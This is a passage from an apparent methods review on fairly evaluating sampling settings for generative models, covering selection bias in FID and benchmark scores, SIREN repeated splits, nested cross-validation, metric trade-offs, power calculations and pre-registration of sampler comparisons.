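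With 50,000 images, the choice of seed seems to have little effect on FID. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) describes in full the Kyutai experiment with 25 networks. For a fixed network, FID varied by 0.14 between seeds around an average of 34.7, or about 0.4%. If the percentage is the same for better models, the best of 16 equally good settings would look about 0.7% better than it is, or 0.02 at a FID of 3. This assumes the settings' errors are independent. Settings that share seeds usually have correlated errors, which makes the bias smaller.

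That matters only for papers that rank samplers by differences in the second decimal place. Retraining the network changed FID by about 1.3%, and Dufour and colleagues recommend treating any smaller difference as inconclusive.

The same paper also recommends tuning the guidance separately for every combination of trained network and sampling seed, with about 14 FID evaluations per combination. This cut the relative spread between networks from 1.26% to 0.67% and changed their ranking, with eight of the 25 moving by five places or more. The reported FID is the lowest one the search finds on the same seed, so it has some selection bias. The bias is probably tiny, because nearby guidance values produce similar images from the same starting noise. Searching with one seed and reporting with another would remove this bias.

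For text-to-image models, a guidance scale that suits short prompts about single objects may do badly on long descriptions. Choosing the scale on one set of prompts and reporting results on another tests whether it works for new prompts of the same kind.

A model's FID can depend heavily on the choice of reference images. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) scores eight image models against several sets of real photographs. RAE, a multi-step model trained on ImageNet, has an FID of 2.61 against the ImageNet validation images and 10.79 against 25,252 web photographs with ImageNet labels. The FID of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a text-to-image model, rises only from 20.14 to 20.60.

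The paper attributes RAE's rise in FID to overfitting, but the change of images may also contribute. The second comparison uses about half as many images, which raises FID somewhat, and web photographs resemble what text-to-image models typically learn from. RAE's tuned guidance scale of 1.42 also beats a scale of 7 on the web photographs, with an FID of 10.79 against 15.02, so the setting transfers well. The ranking of the models is less stable. RAE leads SiT, another multi-step model, on the validation images (2.61 against 3.83), but SiT is slightly ahead on the web photographs (10.18 against 10.79).

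Even the choice between ImageNet's training and validation images as the reference set may affect FID. For several models, the benchmark's FIDs are well above those originally published, for example 3.85 instead of 1.70 for the one-step model iMF. The paper suggests that the gaps come from differences in seeds and hardware, and perhaps from the use of training images as the reference. Seeds can't be the main reason if they change FID by only 0.4%.

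### Repeated splits and SIREN

A single split wastes data, and its result depends on which items land in each part. Zhang and colleagues developed a procedure called SIREN that repeats the split and adds a confidence interval. They designed it for automatic prompt search with language models, but it works for any list of settings, including temperatures.

The search for good prompts uses its own items and ends with a shortlist of candidates. SIREN freezes the shortlist and takes a separate pool of items. It then

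1. splits the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half,
2. gives each candidate a weight based on its score on the scoring half,
3. averages the candidates' held-out scores with these weights, and
4. repeats this for ten splits and averages the results.

If candidate $k$ scores $S_k$ on the scoring half, as a fraction between 0 and 1, its weight is

$$q_k = \frac{e^{S_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{S_j/\tau}}.$$

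The formula has the same form as the one for token probabilities, but here $\tau$ controls how strongly SIREN favours the best candidates.

Soft weights make the confidence interval more reliable. When two candidates are nearly tied, the winner can change from split to split, and the formula for the interval doesn't account for the resulting variation. In simulations with two candidates, 95% intervals based on picking a single winner contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time. With soft weights, the figure stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

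SIREN computes its interval with a bootstrap over items. Each item can affect the estimate directly, through the held-out scores, and indirectly, by changing the weights. SIREN estimates the sum of both effects for every item. It then draws a random multiplier for each item 2,000 times and records how much the estimate would move. An item keeps the same multiplier across all splits, models and budgets, because a hard question tends to lower all their scores together. The bootstrap doesn't rerun the search, so the interval covers uncertainty from which items happened to be in the pool, but not the chance that another search would have produced a different shortlist.

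### SIREN's results

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They tuned prompts for 11 language models at four budgets, once by random search and once with the optimisation program DSPy. They compared SIREN with three simpler ways of reporting: the highest score on the full pool, the held-out score of the winner in a single split, and the average held-out score of the winners in ten splits.

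In the table, the number before the bracket is the average bias in percentage points. The number in brackets shows how often the method correctly told whether tuning had improved on the default prompt, out of 44 cases:

| Questions and search | Highest score | One split | Ten splits | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random | +3.06 (21) | +1.48 (35) | +2.25 (29) | −0.01 (42) |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 (33) | −0.37 (31) | +0.67 (39) | −0.05 (43) |
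| Law, random | +1.90 (15) | +1.73 (20) | +1.17 (27) | +0.08 (42) |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 (40) | +0.43 (35) | +0.08 (40) | −0.20 (40) |

SIREN was right in 167 of 176 cases, while the highest score was right in only 109. But the table measures every method against the value of SIREN's own soft average, which differs from the best candidate's score even when chance plays no part.

With $\tau = 1$, the value used in these experiments, the weights are almost equal. If two candidates score 40% and 30%, the better one gets a weight of only 52.5%, and SIREN reports about 35%. A user would run the better candidate and get 40%, but this correct score appears to have a bias of five points when compared with 35%. With $\tau = 0.01$, the better candidate would get almost all the weight, but the interval would again be unreliable near a tie.

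The results for ten splits confirm that this matters. They are not inflated by reusing items, yet they exceed the reference by up to 2.25 points. In each row, the highest score is only 0.7 to 0.9 points above the ten-split result. This gap is a better guide to selection bias than the first column, though it slightly overstates the bias because choosing on half the pool leads to slightly worse choices.

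Zhang and colleagues address the problem in an appendix by comparing each method with its own target. The average error is then only +0.22 points for the highest score and −0.05 for SIREN, and both get the direction right in 165 of 176 cases. The 0.22 figure probably understates the bias, because they treat the scores on the observed items as the candidates' true quality, which includes any luck the winner had on those items. The selection bias in these experiments is therefore probably between about 0.2 and 0.9 points, which agrees with the results for classifiers in the previous section.

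Their simulations isolate the effect of luck more cleanly because all the candidates were equally good. With 500 items, the highest score was 1.5 points too high for three candidates and 4.0 points too high for 50, while SIREN's error stayed within 0.4 points. A system with 50 candidates had a higher best score than one with three in 94.0% of trials, close to the 94.3% predicted by the formula $K_A/(K_A+K_B)$, where $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the two systems' numbers of candidates.

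One of the experiments is a sweep of a sampler. Zhang and colleagues ran the language model Qwen3-8B at 18 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.8 on 164 programming tasks. They used 100 tasks to pick the ten best temperatures and 64 for reporting, and repeated this with many different divisions of the tasks. At the smaller budget, these were the errors in percentage points, again measured against SIREN's soft average:

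| Way of reporting | Average error | Typical size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | +2.60 | 2.61 |
| One split | +0.12 | 4.25 |
| Ten splits | −0.49 | 1.91 |
| SIREN | −0.08 | 1.39 |

The score from a single split was right on average, but it was usually further from the true score than the highest score was, because there were only 64 tasks to divide. Repeating the split ten times cut the typical error by more than half. On a benchmark this small, a researcher who wants an unbiased score should use many splits or find more tasks.

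### Cross-validation without retraining

Nested cross-validation is the older way to use every item for both tuning and scoring. The researcher divides the data into, say, five folds. For each fold, the researcher does a complete tuning run on the other four, using an inner cross-validation to compare settings, and then scores the chosen setting on the fold left out. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) reports that its authors could not trace who first used the name but had used the method since 2005. Varma and Simon recommended it at about the same time.

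The result, like $\theta(B)$, describes a method together with its tuning. The drawback is the number of models to train, which *RobustModelMaker* (2026) gives as the number of outer folds times the number of inner folds times the number of settings. Five outer folds, five inner folds and 16 settings require 400 models. *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues that nested cross-validation is usually more than a practitioner needs to choose a classifier.

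Samplers avoid most of the computation in cross-validation because the network is already trained. The answer to one puzzle doesn't depend on which other puzzles are in the fold, so a researcher who has swept 16 fixed settings over all 2,000 puzzles already has every score that cross-validation needs. The researcher chooses the setting that scores best on 1,600 puzzles, records its score on the other 400, and repeats this for all five folds.

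In the running example, this gives a standard error of about 1.10 points and a shortfall of 0.22, both lower than with the split of 500 and 1,500. But it requires the full 32,000 answers, and different folds may choose different settings, in which case the score describes the tuning procedure rather than a single setting that a reader could copy. If earlier results determine which settings the search tries next, the search has to run again for every fold.

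Zhang and colleagues compared SIREN with nested cross-validation for one model on the law questions. Nested cross-validation, which took twenty complete tuning runs, gave an average of 32.4% on the outer folds, and SIREN's estimate was 32.7%. The numbers are close, but one model and one subject aren't enough to show that the methods are interchangeable.

### When the metric is the problem

A held-out score is an unbiased estimate of whatever the metric measures. If a setting scores well because of a weakness in the metric, it will score just as well on new items.

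Classifier-free guidance is a good example, because a stronger scale also reduces variety and can add artifacts. Researchers often choose the scale that gives the lowest FID. The benchmark of one-step and multi-step models compares such tuned scales with a common value of 7. It adds two measures that judge each image separately: CLIP Score, which measures how well an image matches its description, and PickScore, which predicts human preference. Higher is better for both. SiT chooses its own number of steps, and the other models take 25:

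| Model | Guidance scale | FID | CLIP Score | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAE | 1.42 | 2.61 | 30.31 | 20.43 |
| RAE | 7 | 11.60 | 31.33 | 20.58 |
| SiT | 1.5 | 3.83 | 30.00 | 20.17 |
| SiT | 7 | 22.44 | 31.34 | 20.84 |
| MeanFlow | 1 | 7.74 | 29.90 | 19.76 |
| MeanFlow | 7 | 25.12 | 31.51 | 20.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 3.5 | 20.14 | 32.10 | 22.04 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7 | 20.81 | 31.96 | 21.78 |

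For the first three models, the guidance scale with the better FID has the worse match to the description and the lower predicted preference. The FID gaps of 9 to 19 points can't be luck, so choosing the guidance scale on half the seeds or prompts and reporting on the other half would give the same result.

The three measures sometimes agree. Stable Diffusion does better on all three at the lower scale. MeanFlow, a model designed for one-step generation, also does better on all three at a scale of 1 when it takes only one step, because a scale of 7 then ruins the images.

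The table also does not show that FID is wrong and the other measures are right. FID is sensitive to a loss of variety, while CLIP Score and PickScore cannot detect that a model keeps producing the same few images. PickScore is also a model's prediction, and for RAE the difference is only 0.15. The benchmark supports its conclusions with sample images but has no new ratings from human viewers.

Combining the measures in one number doesn't automatically solve the problem. The benchmark's proposed combined score is FID divided by the square of the CLIP Score, but CLIP Scores vary so little that FID still dominates. RAE's combined score is 28.4 at the low guidance scale and 118.2 at the high one (lower is better), so selecting by the combined score would lead to the same guidance scale as selecting by FID alone.

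Text samplers have the same problem with generative perplexity, since a low temperature will produce low perplexity with new seeds too. A researcher can reduce the problem by choosing the setting with one measure and also reporting the others on the held-out part, or by requiring a minimum level of diversity or text match before looking for the lowest FID or perplexity.

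## Fixing the comparison in advance: pre-registration

A held-out split stops researchers from choosing a sampler's setting on the same items that produce its reported score, but they can still make nearly every other choice after seeing the results. They can switch to a metric that favours the new sampler, drop a strong baseline, leave out a budget where the new sampler loses, or count a lead of 0.3 points as a win. Researchers who pre-register a comparison put these choices in a dated record before anyone examines the data that will decide it. The record fixes the settings, data, metric, baselines, budgets, grounds for excluding outputs, number of comparisons and rule for declaring a winner.

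Suppose a researcher compares a new sampler with an equally good baseline at three budgets, scores both with two metrics, and tests each of the six differences in score at the usual 5% level. If the differences are independent, the new sampler will appear significantly better in at least one test 14% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single test fixed in advance. This happens even if the researcher chose every setting on separate data.

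Such choices can change which sampler looks best. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) compares three samplers on mathematics problems. At 64 NFE, both stochastic samplers beat the deterministic one when the model gets one attempt per problem. The ranking can change with the number of attempts, and with whether the score counts the majority answer or any correct answer. The baseline's grid also matters, because some samplers for diffusion language models sharpen the token probabilities as a side effect. According to *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026), a comparison with a baseline at temperature 1 can therefore attribute to the new sampler a gain that comes from a lower temperature.

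No pre-registered comparison of two samplers seems to have appeared by December 2026, but researchers have pre-registered tests of other methods that act while a language model generates text.

### One parameter and two sets of problems

Sun, Harn and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Intervention KV Retention via Set-Conditioned Diversity*, tested a way to save memory. For each token so far, a language model stores lists of numbers called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. This store, the KV cache, grows with the text. To limit it, a program can keep the entries for a fixed number of tokens, here 64 or 128, and discard the rest. The baseline gives each token $i$ an importance score $s_i$ and keeps the highest. The new method fills the cache one token at a time and subtracts a penalty if a token resembles one it has already kept:

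$$s_i-\lambda\,\max\Big(0,\ \max_{j\ \text{kept}}\cos(v_i,v_j)\Big).$$

Here $v_i$ summarises the token's stored values, and the weight $\lambda$ is the only new parameter.

Sun and colleagues split the 500 problems of MATH-500 in a way that anyone can reproduce. They hashed each problem's identifier, which turns the text into a random-looking number, and divided the result by five. The 201 problems with a remainder of 0 or 1 became the development set, and the other 299 became the confirmation set.

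On the development problems, they tried $\lambda$ at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, with two models and two cache sizes. Their rule was to take the value with the highest average gain, or the smaller value if two were within half a point of each other. The average gains were 0.75, −0.50 and 0.43 points, so they chose $\lambda = 0.5$.

They had also committed code that defined success on the confirmation problems. The method needed a significant gain with the Qwen model at one cache size or more, a positive average gain with the Llama model, and no significant loss with Llama. A weaker result would have led to a narrower claim or none. If the method made no difference and the tests were independent, this rule would announce a success only about 2.5% of the time. These were the results over three seeds:

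| Model | Tokens kept | Gain (points) | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 64 | 1.56 | −0.89 to 4.01 | 0.20 |
| Qwen | 128 | 4.79 | 1.67 to 7.92 | 0.0022 |
| Llama | 64 | 2.23 | 0.56 to 3.90 | 0.0054 |
| Llama | 128 | −0.22 | −2.45 to 2.01 | 0.86 |

The method met all three conditions. Two gains also passed the stricter Bonferroni threshold of 1.25%, which is 5% divided by the number of tests.

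Sun and colleagues report a flaw in their rule that they noticed only after seeing the results. The rule checked for significant losses only with Llama. A significant gain with Qwen at one cache size could therefore have counted as a success despite a significant loss at the other. They kept the rule as committed and added that the verdict is the same if the check covers both models.

The authors had also run the method on the confirmation problems before, with $\lambda=1.0$, and it gained 3.23 points with Qwen at 128 tokens but only 0.67 with Llama at 64. These results could not have affected the choice of $\lambda$, which followed the rule, but they may have encouraged the authors to continue with the method or to require a significant gain only from Qwen. The gain with Llama at 64 tokens is more convincing because neither the earlier run nor the development problems had suggested it.

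They had good reason to want a separate confirmation. An early version had gained 5.6 points on 50 problems with one model, but between 0.2 and 0.5 points on 200 problems with two models.

### A test that every rule failed

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so stopping them as soon as the answer is settled would save computation. One popular method interrupts the model at intervals, asks for its current answer, and stops when recent answers agree. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, listed 3,520 versions of this rule, which differ in how often they ask, how many recent answers they compare and how many must agree. They tested the rules in 18 environments, each a combination of model, benchmark and seed, and fixed three acceptance gates in advance:

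| Gate | Largest loss of accuracy | Smallest saving of tokens | Environments with a saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.0 points | 10% | at least 80% |
| Balanced | 2.0 points | 20% | at least 80% |
| Token-efficient | 3.5 points | 30% | at least 70% |

No rule passed any gate on the development problems, although 478 had passed the conservative gate on the training problems. Researchers who used only the training problems could have reported hundreds of successes. Mo and colleagues had committed to leaving the gates unchanged and, if no rule passed a gate, to reporting that as the finding.

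A gate that nothing passes may be too strict, so they ran a different method, DEER, through the same procedure. DEER stops the reasoning at a natural break if the model's confidence in a trial answer is high. It passed all three gates, and at the conservative one it lost 0.33 points of accuracy and used 28.2% fewer tokens.

The record also specified that every environment counts equally in the average, although the development set has 100 problems from MATH-500 and only six from the competition AIME 2024. One extra wrong answer in a single AIME environment therefore lowers the average by 0.93 points, nearly the whole conservative allowance. Under this average, 40 rules stay within the allowance, and the best of them saves 0.21% of the tokens. If every problem counts equally instead, 634 rules stay within it, and the best saves 9.13%. No rule passes any gate under either average, but the best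 rule comes much closer to the required 10% when problems count equally.

### How large a difference counts

A decision rule needs a threshold that suits the amount of noise in the results. In *CogRSI*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a program that writes its own principles for answering questions about what characters in a story know. In each round, the program tests up to four competing principles and keeps one only if it raises accuracy on trial questions by a set margin. The researchers chose a margin of 3 points. In simulations with four useless candidates, one passed that margin about 10% of the time, compared with 70% for a margin of 1 point.

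The evaluation of the program had one registered primary hypothesis and four secondary ones. The primary hypothesis was that the full program would beat a simpler version on the main test, but the gap was 0.0 points. In a secondary comparison, which used pairs of stories that differ in one fact, the full program got both answers right 5.1 points more often than a version without a special check for such pairs. Without the registration, this secondary result could have been presented as the main one.

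Four independent tests at the 5% level have up to a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive. Zheng and colleagues planned to account for this with Holm's correction. The smallest of the four p-values must be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and 0.05, and testing stops at the first failure. Holm's correction limits the chance of any false positive to 5% and detects at least as many real effects as Bonferroni's.

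They also registered a margin for declaring two versions practically equal. A small study rarely finds significant differences, so failing to find one is poor evidence of equality. They therefore required the whole 90% interval for the difference to lie between −3 and 3 points. One comparison tested whether inheriting tools from earlier rounds helps. The difference was 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 1.5, so the two versions counted as practically equal. In a related comparison, the 95% interval ran from −2.0 to 4.1, which looks too wide for the same conclusion. A margin of 3 points would be too generous for samplers, since many papers claim improvements of less than one point.

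### How many items a comparison needs

Two comparisons of truncation samplers come close to pre-registration. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, took each sampler's setting from its source paper. Before running four of the models, La Rosa also set a criterion for choosing which of them would get the full comparison. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, stated beforehand which result would count against one of their ideas. They call this "specified in advance" rather than "pre-registered" because they had no external record of it.

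La Rosa's results also show why the record should fix the number of items. On six models that tolerate high temperatures well, the largest gain from any truncation sampler at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0 was 3.3 points, but with only 50 questions per task, the upper confidence limit on that gain was 9.0 points. The study found no improvement, but it could easily have missed an improvement of several points.

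A researcher can calculate the necessary number beforehand. Suppose samplers A and B answer the same $n$ items. The difference on an item is 1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 if they agree. If they disagree on a fraction $d$ of the items and B's true lead is $\delta$, this difference has variance $d-\delta^2$. To detect the lead in 80% of studies at the 5% level, it must equal $1.960+0.842$ standard errors, which gives

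$$n = (1.960+0.842)^2\,\frac{d-\delta^2}{\delta^2}.$$

For a 1-point lead and disagreement on 10% of items, $n$ is roughly 7,800. Other cases are:

| Items on which the samplers disagree | 1-point lead | 2-point lead | 3-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 970 | 430 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 1,950 | 860 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 1,740 |

GSM8K has 1,319 questions, about a sixth of the 7,800 needed. If two methods disagree on 10% of the questions, a researcher would detect a true 1-point lead only 21% of the time. The true lead must be 2.4 points for the researcher to detect it 80% of the time. A significant result would also exaggerate a 1-point lead, because only measured leads of at least 1.7 points would be significant.

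Samplers that draw at random may disagree on more than 10% of items. Wang's rule of thumb, a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores, implies disagreement on 24% of items at a solve rate of 40%. Detecting a 1-point lead would then take about 18,800 items. Khanbayov and Kurban estimate that their pairs of samplers need 14,686 to 23,727 prompts with one answer each. At 80% power and the 5% level, those numbers would correspond to disagreement on 19% to 30% of prompts.

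They also found a way to compare samplers with less data. Most truncation rules keep the top part of the list of tokens sorted by probability, so one sampler's kept set always contains the other's. Their program draws a token from the larger set. If the token is also in the smaller set, the program adds it to both texts. Otherwise, it adds the token only to the text of the sampler with the larger set, draws again from the smaller set for the other text, and continues the two texts separately. Each text still follows its own sampler's probabilities, but questions on which the texts never separate add no noise to the measured gap between the samplers.

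For min-p at 0.05 and top-p at 0.95 on GSM8K, this trick cut the variance of the gap by a factor of 3.8, compared with only using the same questions. With eight answers per question as well, GSM8K would be large enough to detect a 1-point gap between these two samplers. AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, would need about 210 answers per problem, and possibly no number would be enough. The trick requires both samplers to use the same temperature, so it doesn't directly apply when each has its own tuned temperature.

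### A protocol for two samplers

Existing templates cover much of what a registration needs. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, provide a form for language-model experiments, with fields for the decoding settings, the handling of unreadable outputs and the exact items. *Entropy Across the Bridge* (2026) gives a procedure for comparing time-step schedules while keeping the network, solver type, NFE and seeds the same. The procedure produces a table of scores, and a registration also has to state how to interpret that table.

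The protocol below compares an established sampler A with a new sampler B on Sudoku puzzles, because a researcher can generate as many new puzzles as the comparison needs:

| Item | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the named network, B solves more hard puzzles than A when each sampler keeps one setting at all budgets. |
| Budgets | Allow 8, 16 and 32 network passes per puzzle, and count the actual passes. Also report running times from one machine. |
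| Grid | List 16 settings for each sampler. Add none later. |
| Selection | Run every setting on 2,000 puzzles. Choose the one with the highest accuracy averaged over the three budgets; on a tie, take the lower temperature. |
| Reporting data | Generate 10,000 new puzzles after registration, using a public random number that did not yet exist when the record was made. Replace any that occur in the training or selection data. |
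| Primary result | Subtract A's accuracy from B's on the new puzzles, averaged over the three budgets. Resample whole puzzles to get the intervals. |
| Decision | B wins if the 95% interval lies above zero, and A wins if it lies below. If it includes zero, call the samplers practically equal if the 90% interval lies within ±1 point, and otherwise call the result undecided. |
| Secondary results | Test the gap at each budget with Holm's correction. |
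| Failures | Count unfinished or invalid grids as wrong. Rerun a puzzle only after a hardware fault, with the same seed. |
| Deviations | List each one with its date and reason, and give the result with and without it where possible. |
| Publication | Deposit this record and the analysis code with a public registry. Post the outcome by a stated date, whoever wins. |

If the samplers disagree on 10% of puzzles at each budget, this test detects a true 1-point average lead at least 88% of the time. If they are equally good, it finds them practically equal at least 87% of the time. The selection puzzles show how often the chosen settings disagree, so the record can include a formula that raises the number of puzzles above 10,000 if necessary. Testing each budget separately, with Bonferroni's correction for three tests, requires about 10,500 puzzles for 80% power.

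The whole comparison takes 4.7 million network passes, three quarters of them for selection. ERC's sweep for a single GSM8K curve took 8.3 million.

In *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026), every seed of a registered test came from a hash that combined the protocol with a random value. The random value prevents the researcher from generating several sets of puzzles and keeping the most favourable. Researchers who can't generate new items can still check whether their sample is large enough without learning which method is ahead, by counting the items on which the methods disagree and leaving out which method each item favours. *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* (2026), a study of programs for computer-aided design, describes running a power check of this kind before computing any direction or p-value.

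### What registration can't guarantee

A reader has to trust the date on the record. Sun, Mo and Zheng and their colleagues all kept their rules in their own repositories. A hash proves that a file has not changed since the hash became public, but if the file and its hash both stay in a private repository, nobody outside can tell when they were written. An author can also set the date of a repository entry by hand. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) acknowledges that its pre-registrations are "local records, not a third-party registry". A registry such as the Open Science Framework stores a copy and supplies its own date.

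Even a registry can't show that researchers had not already run the experiment. Thomas and colleagues solve this by running the deciding test on the first suitable language model released after registration. They took prompts and decoding settings that had produced a false effect in one model and tried them on the next. In about 73% of cases the false effect did not carry over, and in their own registered test six of seven did not. Researchers could register a comparison of samplers in the same way and run it on the next model in a named family. A sampler's lead that depends on one model would probably disappear, but about a quarter of the false effects survived, so a test on one new model is not conclusive.

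Unfavourable results can also stay hidden. If 20 groups each register a test of a new sampler that is no better than the old one, there is a 40% chance that at least one finds a significant improvement. Readers will be misled if only that group publishes. Registries also allow authors to keep a record private for a time. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) registered its study in November 2026 with an embargo until July 2027, which was lifted when the paper was posted. If the paper had been abandoned, the registration would have stayed private for eight months. Even a public list of registrations helps only if someone checks which ones never led to a result.

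Public benchmarks create a further problem because researchers have often seen results on them while developing a method. For three benchmarks, CogRSI's confirmation questions came from test sets on which the authors had already run rival methods, and they had read some of those methods' failures to diagnose them. Researchers can disclose such exposure in a registration, though they can't undo it. In the registration for *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), the authors stated that they had already seen one model's accuracy on GSM8K and on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

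Ordinary problems can also lead researchers to deviate from a plan. During CogRSI's analysis, a language model's replies hit a length limit, so Zheng and colleagues raised the limit and reran the affected cases. The number of principles they judged invalid rose from 165 to 286, and they report both figures. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* followed a stricter rule: a single recorded deviation made every claim "descriptive only". Such a rule keeps researchers from explaining deviations away, but a trivial fault can then leave a whole study without conclusions.

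A yes-or-no verdict can also depend on chance when a result is close to the threshold. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026), a registered tournament of survey methods, repeated all 118 of its comparisons with new seeds. Two verdicts changed, both for results at the threshold. Each verdict should therefore come with the size of the difference and its interval.

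Exploratory sweeps remain useful, partly for finding out which comparison to register. Sun and colleagues rejected seven other ideas before the one they registered, and they describe that earlier work as retrospective. The survey tournament reports an analysis that its authors thought of later "beside the registered result, not in its place". A paper on samplers can likewise report its full sweep as exploratory and use the registered comparison to support its claim that one sampler is better.
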